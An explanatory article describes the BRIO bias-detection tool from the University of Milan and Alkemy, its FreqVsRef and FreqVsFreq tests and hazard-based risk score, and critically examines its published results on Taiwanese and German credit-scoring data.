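# The BRIO bias-detection tool and its use on AI credit scoring

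## What BRIO is and what it is for

BRIO is a software tool that looks for bias in classifiers, which are models that sort people or things into categories. Researchers at the University of Milan built the first version in 2023 with the Italian company Alkemy, and they have tried it mostly on credit scoring. The user gives BRIO a table of people, the model's output for each person, and the name of a sensitive feature (often called a protected attribute), such as gender or age, whose groups the user wants to compare. BRIO calculates how often each group received each output and reports a possible fairness violation when the frequencies differ too much. Its FreqVsRef test compares the observed frequencies with a reference distribution that the user chooses, and its FreqVsFreq test compares the groups with one another. A later module combines many such comparisons into a single risk score.

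### How credit scoring works and where bias enters

In credit scoring, a lender feeds an applicant's data (savings, past loans, employment and so on) into a model, which returns a score for how likely the applicant is to repay. The lender then makes a decision by comparing the score with a cut-off. The traditional model is a scorecard. The modeller divides each variable into ranges, gives each range points according to how past borrowers in that range repaid, and adds up the applicant's points. Coraglia, Genco and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI fairness in credit scoring with the BRIO tool*, built a scorecard from a public German dataset and counted everyone with 550 points or more as a good risk. They acknowledge that 550 was a choice and point out that a lender can move the cut-off to treat some groups more fairly. The same scorecard can therefore do better or worse on a fairness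 test depending on the cut-off.

Coraglia and colleagues write that bias can enter through the historical data, the design of the algorithm and the decision-making around it. Suppose a bank used to turn away most young applicants. Its records then contain few young people who borrowed and repaid, so a model trained on those records has little evidence that young people repay. Deleting the age column may not fix this, because length of employment or home ownership carries some of the same information.

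*Bias Amplification Chains in ML-based Systems with an Application to Credit Scoring*, by Buda, Coraglia and colleagues (November 2024), describes the problem as a chain. The people in the training data may not resemble the population, and the people the model later scores may not resemble those in the training data. The model's predictions may also differ between groups by more than the groups' repayment records do, in which case the model has added bias to any already in the data.

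### Who built it

BRIO is named after "Bias, Risk and Opacity in AI", a research project with Italian state funding. The project ran from 1 June 2022 to 31 May 2025 under Giuseppe Primiero, a logician in the University of Milan's philosophy department (University of Milan, *BIAS, RISK, OPACITY in AI*). The other partners were the Politecnico di Milano, the universities of Genoa and Naples, and the National Research Council in Trento, according to the announcement of the closing meeting (University of Milan, 2025). Much of the plan was philosophical or formal. The researchers wanted an account of what makes an AI system trustworthy, a taxonomy of biases and risks, logics for reasoning about them, and ways of explaining what opaque models do. Their publications include some pure category theory. Because logicians made the tool, its credit-risk expertise had to come from elsewhere.

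The programming partner was Alkemy's Deep Learning and Big Data Department, which the BRIO project's page describes as an internal innovation team of the Alkemy group. Coraglia, D'Asaro and colleagues (2023) presented the result in *BRIOxAlkemy* at a workshop in Rome that November. Three of the seven authors worked at Alkemy. The team wrote the tool for developers and data scientists who want to check their own models, a narrower audience than the regulators and auditors who might now want to read its results.

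A spin-off company, MIRAI S.r.l., followed. It develops systems for verifying and supervising machine learning, with particular attention to fairness, bias and transparency, according to the University of Milan's *Spin-Offs* page. Greta Coraglia, the first author of both papers on the tool, is a founder and started working there in March 2024, according to Coraglia's CV. Primiero is also a co-founder and the company's Chief Research Officer, according to *BRIO*, Politecnico di Torino's notice for a seminar he gave in July 2025.

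CRIF, a credit bureau in Bologna, became involved with the 2024 paper, and two of its employees, Enrico Bagli and Pietro Giuffrida, were among the seven authors. A credit bureau collects records of people's borrowing and supplies them to lenders, so CRIF knows the business that BRIO's authors wanted to study. However, the paper used the public German dataset rather than CRIF's own records, so CRIF's involvement is no evidence that anyone has tried BRIO on a working lender's customers.

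Coraglia, Primiero and their Milan colleague Francesco Genco co-wrote all three of these papers on BRIO and credit, and by 2024 each was affiliated with MIRAI. This is normal for a young research tool, but it means the evidence in its favour comes from people with a stake in it.

### The idea behind the test

BRIO grew out of a logic called TPTND (Trustworthy Probabilistic Typed Natural Deduction), which D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero set out in *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system* (2022; journal version 2025). TPTND has rules for deriving statements about programs whose outputs vary by chance, and one of them defines when to trust such a program. It compares the frequency f of some output over n runs with the probability a that the output ought to have. The program is trusted if |a − f| ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) is a margin that depends on the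 number of runs. They leave the choice of margin to the application and mention the 95% confidence interval as one option. For a fair coin, that interval allows a gap of about 0.098 after 100 tosses and about 0.031 after 1,000. A coin that lands heads 55 times in 100 therefore passes, while one that lands heads 550 times in 1,000 fails, although the frequency is the same. The rule does not refer to how the program works inside, and it applies even when nobody knows the program's own probabilities.

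BRIO adapts this approach to decisions about people. Applicants replace the runs of the program, and either the user's reference distribution or the frequency in another group replaces the expected probability. Instead of the gap |a − f|, BRIO computes a divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is 0 when they are identical. BRIO reports a possible violation when the divergence exceeds a threshold, which replaces ε(n). The tool uses its own formula for the threshold, so a violation is not equivalent to a failed significance test, although the underlying logic would allow such a test.

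The test uses only outputs, so it works equally on a scorecard, a neural network or a human loan officer's decisions. It also works on the raw data. Buda and colleagues ran it on the borrowers' recorded defaults, treating them as the predictions of a perfect classifier, to measure the disparity already present before a model was applied.

Because BRIO stays outside the model, it has no built-in way to repair a bias it finds, and Coraglia and colleagues explain in the 2023 paper that the result does not necessarily show which points a developer should work on.

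### What kind of fairness this is

Four of the many fairness metrics researchers have proposed matter for reading a BRIO result. Demographic parity requires that groups receive the favourable output at equal rates, so a lender that approves 70% of men must approve 70% of women. Conditional demographic parity requires equal rates only among people who are alike in some other respect that the lender may legitimately consider, so men without savings are compared with women without savings. Equal opportunity requires that, in every group, the lender approve the same share of the people who would repay. Calibration requires that a given score correspond to the same repayment rate in every group, so if 90% of the men with 600 points repay, 90% of the women with 600 points must as well.

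Coraglia and colleagues group BRIO with demographic parity and its conditional form. They add that it does not use the ground truth, which here is the lender's record of whether the borrower defaulted. Equal opportunity and calibration both require that record. Defaults take months or years to show up, and a lender who rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. Because BRIO does not need these outcomes, it can run on the day the model produces its scores, but it also cannot distinguish a mistaken rejection from a correct one.

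It also matters whether the test is applied to the score or to the decision. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) observe in *Mind the Gap* that most work on fair machine learning defines fairness criteria for predictions and gives little attention to how people use those predictions. A well-calibrated score can still lead to very unequal approval rates once the lender applies a cut-off, because one group may have more members just below it. In the 2024 credit study, Coraglia and colleagues set a 550-point cut-off and then tested the resulting good and bad labels, so their findings concern the scorecard and the cut-off together.

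### The software as it stands

Anyone can install BRIO as a Python package with the command `pip install brio`. The package contains one class for each of the two tests. BRIO also has a browser interface that runs on the user's own computer through Docker, a program that bundles software with everything it needs to run, so a lender can use it without sending applicants' records to anyone. The user uploads the data, picks the sensitive feature and other settings from menus, and can export the results for each subgroup as a spreadsheet file.

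The BRIO package was last updated on 6 March 2024, according to DepScope's *brio*, an index page that tracks software packages, and version 1.1.0 was still current in late November 2026. The description that Alkemy publishes with the package dates from September 2023. It covers the two bias tests and lists the risk measure as a future plan. The risk measure has since appeared in the 2024 paper, but a user who wants it should check the code repository before relying on the package. The repository seems to be more recent, since Buda and colleagues point to a folder there with the full results of their November 2024 study.

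In 2023 Coraglia and colleagues announced a module that would measure a model's opacity, the "O" in BRIO, using techniques related to feature weighting, which estimates how much each input influences the output. Alkemy's description from the same year calls the opacity section of the tool "now empty", and it appears to have stayed empty. Primiero's abstract for the 2025 seminar covers only bias and risk, and LUCI Lab's *Logics for algorithmic bias detection and mitigation* lists data fairness, model fairness and risk analysis as the parts of BRIO.

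It is unclear whether BRIO is open source or proprietary. The BRIO project's release notice calls the software open source, the code is in a public repository on the DLBD-Department GitHub page, and DepScope lists its licence as MIT, which lets anyone reuse and sell the code. Yet Buda and colleagues, all affiliated with MIRAI, call BRIO "proprietary software" in a paper that also links to the open code. The 2025 seminar notice describes it as a tool "developed by MIRAI" and doesn't mention Alkemy. BRIO could be both open and proprietary, because the MIT licence would allow MIRAI to build a closed product on the public code. That is probably what happened, but the public documents do not explain how the two versions relate or whether they calculate the same numbers. Anyone who receives a BRIO report from a vendor should ask which version produced it and whether the public package gives the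 same result on the same data.

### Why lenders need such tests

European banking supervisors were asking for something like BRIO before it existed. Coraglia and colleagues quote a 2020 report in which the European Banking Authority said that a model must protect groups against "(direct or indirect) discrimination". Indirect discrimination is harder to detect. A lender can show that gender is not among the model's inputs, but only a comparison of outputs will show whether women still fare worse.

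The stronger reason is now the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example of a high-risk use. Leaseurope, the trade body of the European leasing industry, notes that this category covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, meaning individuals rather than companies.

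The duties for this category were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to a timeline by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 as the date from which the rules apply to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring.

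The same amendment changes what lenders can test for. BRIO can compare groups only if the data record who belongs to each one, and European data protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion and health. Gender and age are not special categories, which is one reason they are easier to test for. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the Omnibus allows more processing of special categories to detect and correct bias. A lender that has never recorded its applicants' ethnicity would still have to collect or estimate it before BRIO could compare ethnic groups.

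## Setting up a test and calculating the result

Several settings in a BRIO test can change the result on the same data. Suppose a lender uses a model to assess 500 men and 500 women, then approves 400 of the men (80%) and 350 of the women (70%). BRIO may or may not report this gap as a possible violation, depending on the settings the user chose.

### Loading the data and choosing the features

In the browser interface, the user uploads either a table ready for analysis or a raw dataset with the code that prepares it. The user then picks the target feature (the column with the model's output) and the sensitive feature. In the Python package, these are `target_variable` and `root_variable`.

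Because BRIO works with frequencies, both columns must contain categories. A credit score has to become a label such as "approved" or "rejected", and ages have to become bands. The choice of bands affects which differences the test can detect. In the 2024 credit study, Coraglia and colleagues divided applicants at 27, 37 and 47, while Buda and colleagues divided the same German dataset at 25, 40 and 60. If a lender treats 22-year-olds badly and 26-year-olds well, the first set of bands will partly hide the difference because it groups them together.

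### Comparing with a reference: FreqVsRef

FreqVsRef suits a user who can say what the rates ought to be. The user supplies a reference distribution P, and BRIO uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far each group's observed distribution Q is from it:

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over the possible outputs x, which here are approval and rejection. Say the lender takes 80% approval as the reference for everyone. The men match it exactly, so their divergence is 0. For the women, the formula gives 0.8 · log₂(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 · log₂(0.2/0.3), or about 0.037. Kullback-Leibler has no upper limit, so BRIO rescales it to lie between 0 and 1:

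D′ = 1 − exp(−D_KL)

This hardly changes small values, and the women end up at 0.036.

The divergence is not symmetric. An observed rate of 80% against a reference of 70% would give 0.040. Coraglia and colleagues defend this asymmetry in the 2023 paper by arguing that the two distributions have different roles, since one is the ideal and the other is what the system did.

The result depends heavily on the reference. If the lender had chosen 75% for everyone, the men would score 0.011 and the women 0.009. Both groups would look close to the ideal, even though the ten-point gap between them would be unchanged. Anyone judging a FreqVsRef result therefore needs to know who chose the reference and why.

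Zero frequencies and the base of the logarithm can also affect the result. If the lender approved every woman, the observed rejection rate would be zero, and the divergence from any reference with a nonzero rejection rate would be infinite, which the rescaling turns into 1. A small group can easily have no rejections by chance. To avoid this problem, Buda and colleagues used Laplacian smoothing, which adds a small count to every output so that none has a frequency of zero. Both papers by Coraglia and colleagues use base 2 in the printed formula, while Buda and colleagues write "log" without a base. With natural logarithms, the women's 0.036 would become 0.025, which is enough to change some verdicts.

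### Comparing groups with each other: FreqVsFreq

FreqVsFreq needs no reference, which makes it the easier test to defend when nobody knows the right approval rate. It compares the groups directly, so the measure must give the same result whichever group comes first. The user can choose between two such measures.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between the two distributions:

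D_TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

For a yes/no output this is just the gap between the two rates. In the example it is 0.10.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence first averages the two distributions to get a midpoint M, then averages the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each group from that midpoint:

D_JS(P‖Q) = ½ D_KL(P‖M) + ½ D_KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q)

The midpoint of the men's 80% approval rate and the women's 70% is 75%. The men's divergence from this midpoint is 0.0101 and the women's is 0.0092. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the two, about 0.0097, which is roughly a tenth of the total variation distance. For small gaps, the Jensen-Shannon divergence grows with the square of the difference in rates. If the women's approval rate were 75%, total variation would halve to 0.05, but Jensen-Shannon would fall to about 0.0026.

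Total variation is easier to explain to a lender or a regulator, because 0.10 means ten percentage points. The 2023 paper also defines it as the largest difference on any single output, which can differ from half the sum of the absolute differences when a model has four or more outputs. Suppose a model sorts people into four risk classes, and one group's share is 10 points higher than the other's in each of the top two classes and 10 points lower in each of the bottom two. The largest single difference is 0.10, but half the sum is 0.20. A user with four or more classes should check which version the code calculates.

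Neither distance has a sign, so a gap of 0.10 could mean that either the women or the men did worse. The user has to look at the two groups' rates to see which.

### Features with three or more groups

FreqVsRef returns a separate result for each group. FreqVsFreq compares groups in pairs, so a feature with five groups produces ten distances. The user must choose whether to reduce these to one number by taking the maximum, the minimum or the mean.

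Suppose the lender divides applicants into five age bands and approves 70% of the youngest band and 80% of each of the others. Of the ten pairs of bands, the four that include the youngest have a total variation distance of 0.10, and the other six have a distance of 0. The maximum is therefore 0.10, the minimum 0 and the mean 0.04.

The maximum shows the worst case, so it is the natural choice for detecting discrimination. The minimum is useful only when it is high, because then every pair of groups differs by at least that much. Coraglia and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that a user learns very little from a minimum of 0. The mean takes every group into account, but it can obscure one badly treated group when several others are treated well. BRIO therefore also reports the standard deviation of the distances. Here it is about 0.05, larger than the mean, which is a sign that the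 disparity is concentrated in a few pairs.

### Setting the threshold

The user can type in a threshold or let BRIO calculate one. For a calculated threshold, the user first chooses high or low rigour. High rigour, for features that need close attention, puts the threshold between 0.005 and 0.0275. Low rigour, for routine checks, puts it between 0.0275 and 0.05.

These ranges are the same whichever distance the user chooses, although the distances are on very different scales. The results for the 80% and 70% example are as follows.

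| Test | Distance | High rigour (0.005 to 0.0275) | Low rigour (0.0275 to 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqVsFreq, total variation | 0.10 | violation | violation |
| FreqVsFreq, Jensen-Shannon | 0.0097 | depends on the exact threshold | no violation |
| FreqVsRef, women against 80% | 0.036 | violation | depends on the exact threshold |
| FreqVsRef, women against 75% | 0.009 | depends on the exact threshold | no violation |

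So a user will always find a violation here with total variation, but never with Jensen-Shannon at low rigour. If the men's approval rate stayed at 80%, the women's would have to drop to about 62% before Jensen-Shannon exceeded even the strictest low-rigour threshold. Coraglia and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that Jensen-Shannon is less sensitive and suggest it for preliminary analyses. But people often stop after a preliminary check that finds nothing, so it seems that the more sensitive measure should come first.

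Within each range, the exact threshold depends on the number of groups, n_C, and the number of people in the groups under comparison, n_D. The formula is a weighted average of the two ends of the range:

ε = s · lower + (1 − s) · upper, with s = n_C · n_D

A larger s brings the threshold closer to the strict end. The threshold depends on the number of people because small groups produce coarse frequencies. Among 40 people, one person is 2.5% of the total, so a threshold of 1% would be too strict, whereas among 100 people it might be reasonable. The threshold also depends on the number of groups because a model's bias can be spread over many narrow groups, with only a small difference between any two of them.

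However, the formula doesn't work with raw counts. The threshold stays inside the range only if s is between 0 and 1, but with two groups and 1,000 people, s is 2,000. At high rigour the threshold would then be 2,000 × 0.005 − 1,999 × 0.0275, or about −45. Since no distance is negative, BRIO would report a violation every time, even for two groups with identical rates. The software must therefore rescale the counts first, but neither of the two papers that print the formula explains how. The function to check is `treshold_calculator` (spelled that way in the 2023 paper).

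The rescaling is undocumented, so a user cannot calculate the automatic threshold in advance. However, BRIO returns the threshold ε with each result, and the user can calculate s from it. At high rigour, s equals (0.0275 − ε) / 0.0225. In the example, Jensen-Shannon produces a violation only if the threshold is below 0.0097, so s must be above about 0.79. The papers leave open whether 1,000 people in two groups are enough for s to be that high.

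A lender that has set a limit on how far approval rates may differ can avoid the problem by choosing total variation and entering that limit as the threshold. For example, a limit of five percentage points is a threshold of 0.05, and everyone can see what the test requires.

### Adding conditioning variables

A gap between men and women may have an explanation that the lender considers legitimate. To check for one, the user chooses one or more conditioning variables, and BRIO repeats the test within each subgroup those variables define.

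Suppose the lender's model approves 90% of applicants with savings and 65% of those without, regardless of gender. Of the 500 men, 300 have savings, so the lender approves 270 of them and 130 of the other 200, for a total of 400. Of the 500 women, 100 have savings, so the lender approves 90 of them and 260 of the other 400, for a total of 350. The overall approval rates are 80% and 70%, as before, but the gap between men and women within each subgroup is zero. BRIO would report a violation overall and none in the subgroups.

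This doesn't settle whether the lender is treating women fairly. Buda and colleagues say that the features used for this check should be morally acceptable as a basis for decisions. BRIO can't judge that, so the user has to argue that savings are an acceptable basis.

The subgroup check is worth running even when the overall test finds no violation, although Coraglia and colleagues describe it as a follow-up to one. If the lender favoured women among applicants with savings and men among those without, the two effects could cancel out in the overall result. One experiment in the 2023 paper looks for hidden disparities of this kind. The subgroup check is a separate command in the package, so the user can run it whatever the overall result.

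Each combination of the conditioning variables' categories forms a subgroup. Buda and colleagues used credit history, which has five categories, and the presence of a co-applicant or guarantor, which has three. That makes 15 subgroups, and adding a variable with four categories would make 60. By default, BRIO skips any subgroup with fewer than 30 records, but the user can change this threshold. Skipped subgroups don't count as having passed the test, so a report should include the number of subgroups skipped and the number of people in them.

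Thirty is also a low minimum. In a subgroup of 15 men and 15 women, one extra approval among the men creates a gap of 6.7 percentage points, which exceeds every automatic threshold when the gap is measured by total variation. The minimum applies to the subgroup as a whole, so 29 men and one woman would also qualify.

### Reading the output

The main result is either "True" or "False", and **"False" means that BRIO found a possible bias**. According to Alkemy's package description, the software checks whether the distance is below the threshold, so "True" means that it is. The result for the example with total variation is "False".

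The test result includes the distance, the threshold and, for FreqVsFreq with three or more groups, the standard deviation. FreqVsRef returns a list of distances and a list of True/False values, with one entry per group in each. Each subgroup result also includes the number of records. The browser interface lists the subgroup violations from most to least severe.

### From violations to a hazard score

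A test with many subgroups can produce a long list of results. The risk module first condenses the list into a hazard for each test, and then combines the hazards into one risk value. In the 2024 paper, Coraglia and colleagues start from the usual idea that risk is the likelihood of a failure multiplied by the damage it does. The hazard R of a test is a sum over its lines, where one line is the overall comparison and each subgroup comparison adds another:

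R = Σ δ · q · ∛ε · ∛|e| · w

- δ is 1 if the line is a violation and 0 if it is not, so comparisons that passed add nothing.
- q is the number of people in the comparison divided by the number in the whole dataset. It is 1 for the overall comparison of men and women, and 0.4 for the 400 applicants with savings.
- ε is the threshold for that line.
- e is the difference between the distance and the threshold.
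- w is a weight that depends on whether the user cares more about group fairness or individual fairness.

The hazard calculation uses cube roots because ε and e are typically two or three orders of magnitude smaller than the other factors. The cube roots also reduce the differences between violations, so a violation that exceeds the threshold by eight times as much as another has only twice the hazard, other things being equal.

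Because of the threshold factor, a stricter threshold can produce a lower hazard, even though the distance exceeds it by more. With the total variation distance of 0.10 and q and w set to 1, the distance exceeds a threshold of 0.0275 by 0.0725, and the hazard is ∛0.0275 × ∛0.0725, or about 0.126. With a stricter threshold of 0.005, the excess grows to 0.095, but the hazard falls to about 0.078. The formula is designed this way on the view that failing a lenient test is more serious than failing a strict one, because a strict threshold catches even small disparities.

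That makes sense when comparing two lines of the same test, but it makes hazards from tests with different thresholds hard to compare. An auditor who switches from low to high rigour may find more violations, while the scores for large violations already on the list go down. A stricter threshold lowers the score only if the distance is larger than the old and new thresholds added together. For a violation just over the lenient threshold, the score can rise. For example, a distance of 0.036 scores about 0.056 at a threshold of 0.03 and about 0.068 at 0.015. A lender with a large gap could therefore lower its hazard score by asking for a stricter test, without changing any decisions. The score also depends on the distance measure. At a threshold of 0.005, the same gap between men and women has a hazard of 0.078 with total variation and 0.029 with Jensen-Shannon.

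### The group and individual weightings

The weight w depends on how many features define the people in a comparison. The group setting gives more weight to broad comparisons, such as all men against all women, on the reasoning that a model that treats people differently by gender alone is discriminating on very little information. The individual setting gives more weight to narrow comparisons, such as men and women with the same savings, credit history and guarantor status, on the reasoning that it is worse for gender to make a difference when people have almost everything else in common. Even in the individual setting, BRIO compares rates in small groups, not individual people.

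Coraglia and colleagues say in which direction w moves but give no formula for it. Politecnico di Torino's notice for Primiero's 2025 seminar mentions the number of features as one of the weights in the risk function, also without a formula. Readers therefore can't recalculate a published hazard from the paper alone, even if they have all the distances and thresholds.

### Averaging the hazards into a risk

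The overall risk is the mean of the hazards from n tests:

Risk = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

The risk is a mean, so adding a test that finds nothing lowers it. If the test on gender has a hazard of 0.126 and the lender adds a test on a feature with a hazard of 0, the risk drops to 0.063, although women are no better off. Two risk values are comparable only if they come from the same set of tests with the same settings. Coraglia and colleagues write that the value is fully meaningful only when compared with similar analyses.

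BRIO's risk score is described as lying between 0 and 1, but the published formula does not guarantee this. Suppose a lender approves every man and rejects every woman, so the total variation distance is 1, and the user has set the threshold to 0.5. If the weight w is 1, the overall comparison contributes ∛0.5 × ∛0.5, or 0.63. If the user adds savings as a conditioning variable, the two subgroups together include everyone again and contribute another 0.63, for a hazard of 1.26. With automatic thresholds, a single comparison cannot contribute more than about 0.36, so going above 1 would take at least three rounds of comparisons that each cover the whole dataset. The weight may keep the total below 1, but this cannot be checked without its formula. The published values are far below 1, which limits the practical danger. Still, a reader should not take a risk of 0.01 to mean "1% unfair", because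 the formula does not tie the top of the scale to a maximally unfair model.

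## What the tests found on credit data

BRIO's creators have published results on two sets of credit records, one from Taiwan and one from Germany. On the Taiwanese data, the distances mostly behaved as expected. On the German data, two studies found larger disparities between age groups in a scorecard's output than in the repayment records, although the first study described the model as generally fair. Both studies also reported on gender, but the German dataset does not reliably identify women.

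### Taiwanese credit-card customers

For the 2023 paper, Coraglia and colleagues trained three models to predict which customers of a Taiwanese card issuer would default. The "strong" model was a random forest, which combined the predictions of 200 decision trees. The "weak" model was a forest of 10 trees, and the "lame" model was a single tree that checked at most two conditions for each customer. The team then ran seven experiments, all with FreqVsFreq at low rigour.

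The first experiment compared men and women by total variation distance, and BRIO found no violation for any model. The printed distances are 0.0138 for the strong model, 0.0158 for the weak one and 0.0278 for the lame one. Yet the authors call the strong model's distance the largest and the lame model's "considerably smaller" than the others. A missing zero could explain part of this contradiction, since 0.00278 would be the smallest of the three, but the strong model's distance would still be smaller than the weak one's. The authors suggest from this experiment that more powerful models produce more skewed predictions, but the printed distances show the opposite pattern.

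When the team compared education groups, BRIO reported a violation for all three models, with almost equal distances. The team doubts that education should count as a sensitive feature here. They repeated the sex and education comparisons with the Jensen-Shannon divergence and found the same patterns with smaller numbers.

In the fifth experiment, the team treated payment status, the best predictor of default, as if it were a sensitive feature. A working test should find large differences between customers with good and bad payment records, and BRIO measured much larger distances for payment status than for sex or education.

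The last two experiments compared men and women within each payment-status group, first with Jensen-Shannon and then with total variation. The distances varied widely between groups, especially for the strong model, which is a good reason to run subgroup checks. For the lame model, every distance was zero. If the tree's two questions are both about payment status, everyone with the same status gets the same prediction, so men and women in that group cannot differ. This seems more likely than the paper's explanation, which is that the model could not use payment status to tell customers apart.

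These experiments do not measure how often BRIO misses a real bias or reports a false one, because nobody planted a known bias in the data. They also do not test FreqVsRef or high rigour.

### What the German Credit data record

The German Credit dataset contains 1,000 loans, of which 300 went bad. It is one of the three datasets that fairness researchers use most, according to the 2022 survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*. The survey also summarises the faults that Ulrike Grömping reported in 2019. The loans date from 1973 to 1975 and come from a regional bank in southern Germany. The bank had approved all of them, so the data contain no rejected applicants. The sample also has a much larger share of bad loans than the bank really had.

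Sex and marital status share a single column. The original documentation defines one code in that column as a woman who is married, separated or divorced, but the bank also used it for single men. *South German Credit* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2019), the page for a corrected version of the data, warns that sex cannot be recovered from this column. Researchers who extract a gender column anyway get a "female" group that includes single men.

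The original documentation also reverses the foreign-worker label, which would imply that fewer than 5% of the borrowers were German. The reversal does not change any FreqVsFreq distance, because the test gives the same result whichever group comes first, but it does change which group appears to have had better outcomes. In the June 2024 study, Coraglia and colleagues report that domestic workers had better default outcomes than foreign workers, but with the labels corrected, foreign workers did better.

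Buda and colleagues acknowledge the dataset's limitations, cite Grömping's report and say their purpose is to demonstrate a new method, not to analyse the data comprehensively. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it also means that neither German study is evidence about how a scorecard treats women. The age results are more useful because the age column has no comparable coding error, but they describe people who borrowed half a century ago. The June paper treats the gender and nationality labels as accurate.

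### A scorecard that looks fair on average

The June scorecard had an AUC of 0.8, which means that it gives a randomly chosen good borrower a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one about 80% of the time. Coraglia and colleagues do not mention keeping any records out of training for testing, so they seem to have tested the scorecard on the same borrowers it was trained on.

The tests applied BRIO with the Jensen-Shannon divergence at high rigour, once to the scorecard's good and bad labels and once to the recorded defaults. If the hazards are higher for the scorecard's labels than for the defaults, the model has added to the disparity already present in the defaults. The table gives the hazards with the group weighting.

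| Sensitive feature | Recorded defaults | Scorecard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.00165 | 0.00226 | +37% |
| Age | 0.00617 | 0.00946 | +53% |
| Nationality | 0.01054 | 0.00720 | −32% |
| Mean of the three | 0.00612 | 0.00631 | +3% |
| Published overall risk | 0.00566 | 0.00584 | +3% |

The paper concludes that the model is generally fair and adds no significant bias, based on the difference between the two overall risks, which it gives as 0.02%. But the overall risk is an average, and the fall for nationality (0.00334) almost exactly cancels the rise for age (0.00329). A smaller disparity between German and foreign workers does not help a young applicant. The paper mentions that the difference is more pronounced for age, but bases its conclusion on the average.

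The improvement for nationality is doubtful because the smaller nationality group has fewer than 50 people and the software warned that some classes were empty. The authors say the model corrects a "minor bias" in the data, although 0.01054 is the highest hazard in the table.

The published risks also do not equal the means of the listed hazards. The paper gives these hazards as examples of partial results, so the overall risk may include other tests. Readers therefore cannot reproduce the risk from the paper, but this does not affect its conclusion, because the difference between model and data is about the same whether one uses the published risks or the means.

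It is also unclear how many subgroups BRIO tested. The team chose six conditioning variables: checking account, credit history, savings, guarantors, property and other instalment plans. Crossing all six would create 3,600 subgroups for 1,000 borrowers. By default, BRIO skips subgroups with fewer than 30 people, so it could test at most 33 of them.

### Choosing a cut-off by profit

Coraglia and colleagues also looked at what a fairer cut-off would cost the lender. They first estimate provisions, the money a lender sets aside for bad loans:

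provisions = total credit × bad rate × 0.2

The bad rate is the share of accepted borrowers who default, and 0.2 is an assumed loss fraction. Profit is the interest from accepted borrowers who did not default, minus the provisions. If a lender makes equal loans totalling €1,000,000 at 5% interest and 10% of them default, the provisions are €20,000, the interest on the rest is €45,000, and the profit is €25,000.

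The team calculated both profit and the difference between the scorecard's risk and the data's risk at a range of cut-offs. Neither rose or fell steadily as the cut-off increased. The team suggests that a cut-off around 620, stricter than the 550 used for the main results, balances the two very well.

A lender should not adopt this number. It appears to have been chosen on the same records used to build the scorecard, so it may not work as well on new applicants. The dataset contains no interest rates, and the paper does not explain where its rates came from. According to UCI's page for the corrected data, the credit amounts were transformed in an unknown way, so the calculated profits are not real sums of money. Bad loans were also oversampled, which inflates the bad rate.

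The loss fraction also matters, and the authors acknowledge that a single fixed value is a strong assumption. The UCI Machine Learning Repository page for the original dataset sets the cost of accepting a bad borrower at five times the cost of rejecting a good one. In the profit formula, a bad loan costs roughly 20% of its value and rejecting a good borrower costs the interest, so the ratio is five to one only at an interest rate of 4%. At 10% it is two to one, which would favour a more lenient cut-off. A lender could still repeat the exercise with its own interest rates and losses.

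### Measuring bias along a chain

In November 2024, Buda and colleagues used the German data again to measure where bias grows. Their "bias amplification chain" runs from the population to the training data, then to the people the model scores, and then to the model's predictions.

For the first link, FreqVsRef compared the dataset with Germany's 2024 population. Women make up 50.65% of the population but 30% of the dataset, and people over 60 make up 29.87% and 5%. BRIO reported violations for gender (0.1005), age (0.3812) and marital status (0.0300). The marital-status result is questionable because the printed percentages give a divergence of about 0.021, which might not exceed the automatic threshold.

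The bigger problem is that the authors compared borrowers from the 1970s with the population of 2024. They could not find good data for the earlier period, and they call the mismatch accidental. Even population data from the 1970s would be a poor reference, because the general population includes children, who do not take out loans. A lender checking its own training data should compare it with the people who apply for its loans.

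The second link has no result. The authors describe how one could measure it but do not report a separate test set.

The test of the third link compared hazards for the recorded defaults with hazards for a scorecard's predictions. It used Jensen-Shannon at high rigour, with credit history and guarantors as conditioning variables. In the table, "overall" means the comparison without subgroups, and "total" adds the hazards of the subgroups.

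| Sensitive feature | Defaults, overall | Defaults, total | Scorecard, overall | Scorecard, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0 | 0 | 0.0695 | 0.1673 |
| Age | 0.0202 | 0.0512 | 0.0613 | 0.1480 |
| Marital status | 0 | 0 | 0.0695 | 0.1673 |

For age, the total rose by 189%, but the gap in approval rates may have changed by a different percentage, because the hazard formula uses cube roots and counts only the part of each distance above the threshold. In the overall comparison, the age hazard roughly tripled, so if the threshold was the same in both runs, the excess over it must have grown about 28 times. A percentage like this depends heavily on how narrowly the original data failed the test.

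For gender, the authors could not calculate a percentage because the hazard for the recorded defaults was zero. They conclude that the model introduced new bias, but note that a hazard of zero does not mean perfect balance. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) counts 109 defaults among the 310 borrowers labelled as women (35.2%) and 191 among the 690 labelled as men (27.7%). This gap of 7.5 percentage points has a Jensen-Shannon divergence of about 0.0047, just below the strictest automatic threshold of 0.005. With total variation, the distance would be 0.075, which exceeds every automatic threshold, so the disparity counted as new only because the authors chose the less sensitive distance.

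The marital-status figures look like a mistake. They match the gender figures to about 14 decimal places, which the authors partly explain by saying that all the women in the dataset are married. But by their own percentages, 46% of borrowers are married, separated, divorced or widowed, and only 30% are women. The two tests must therefore group about 160 men differently. Splits this different would almost never give identical hazards, so the marital-status test may have used the gender groups by accident.

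### Why the two German studies differ

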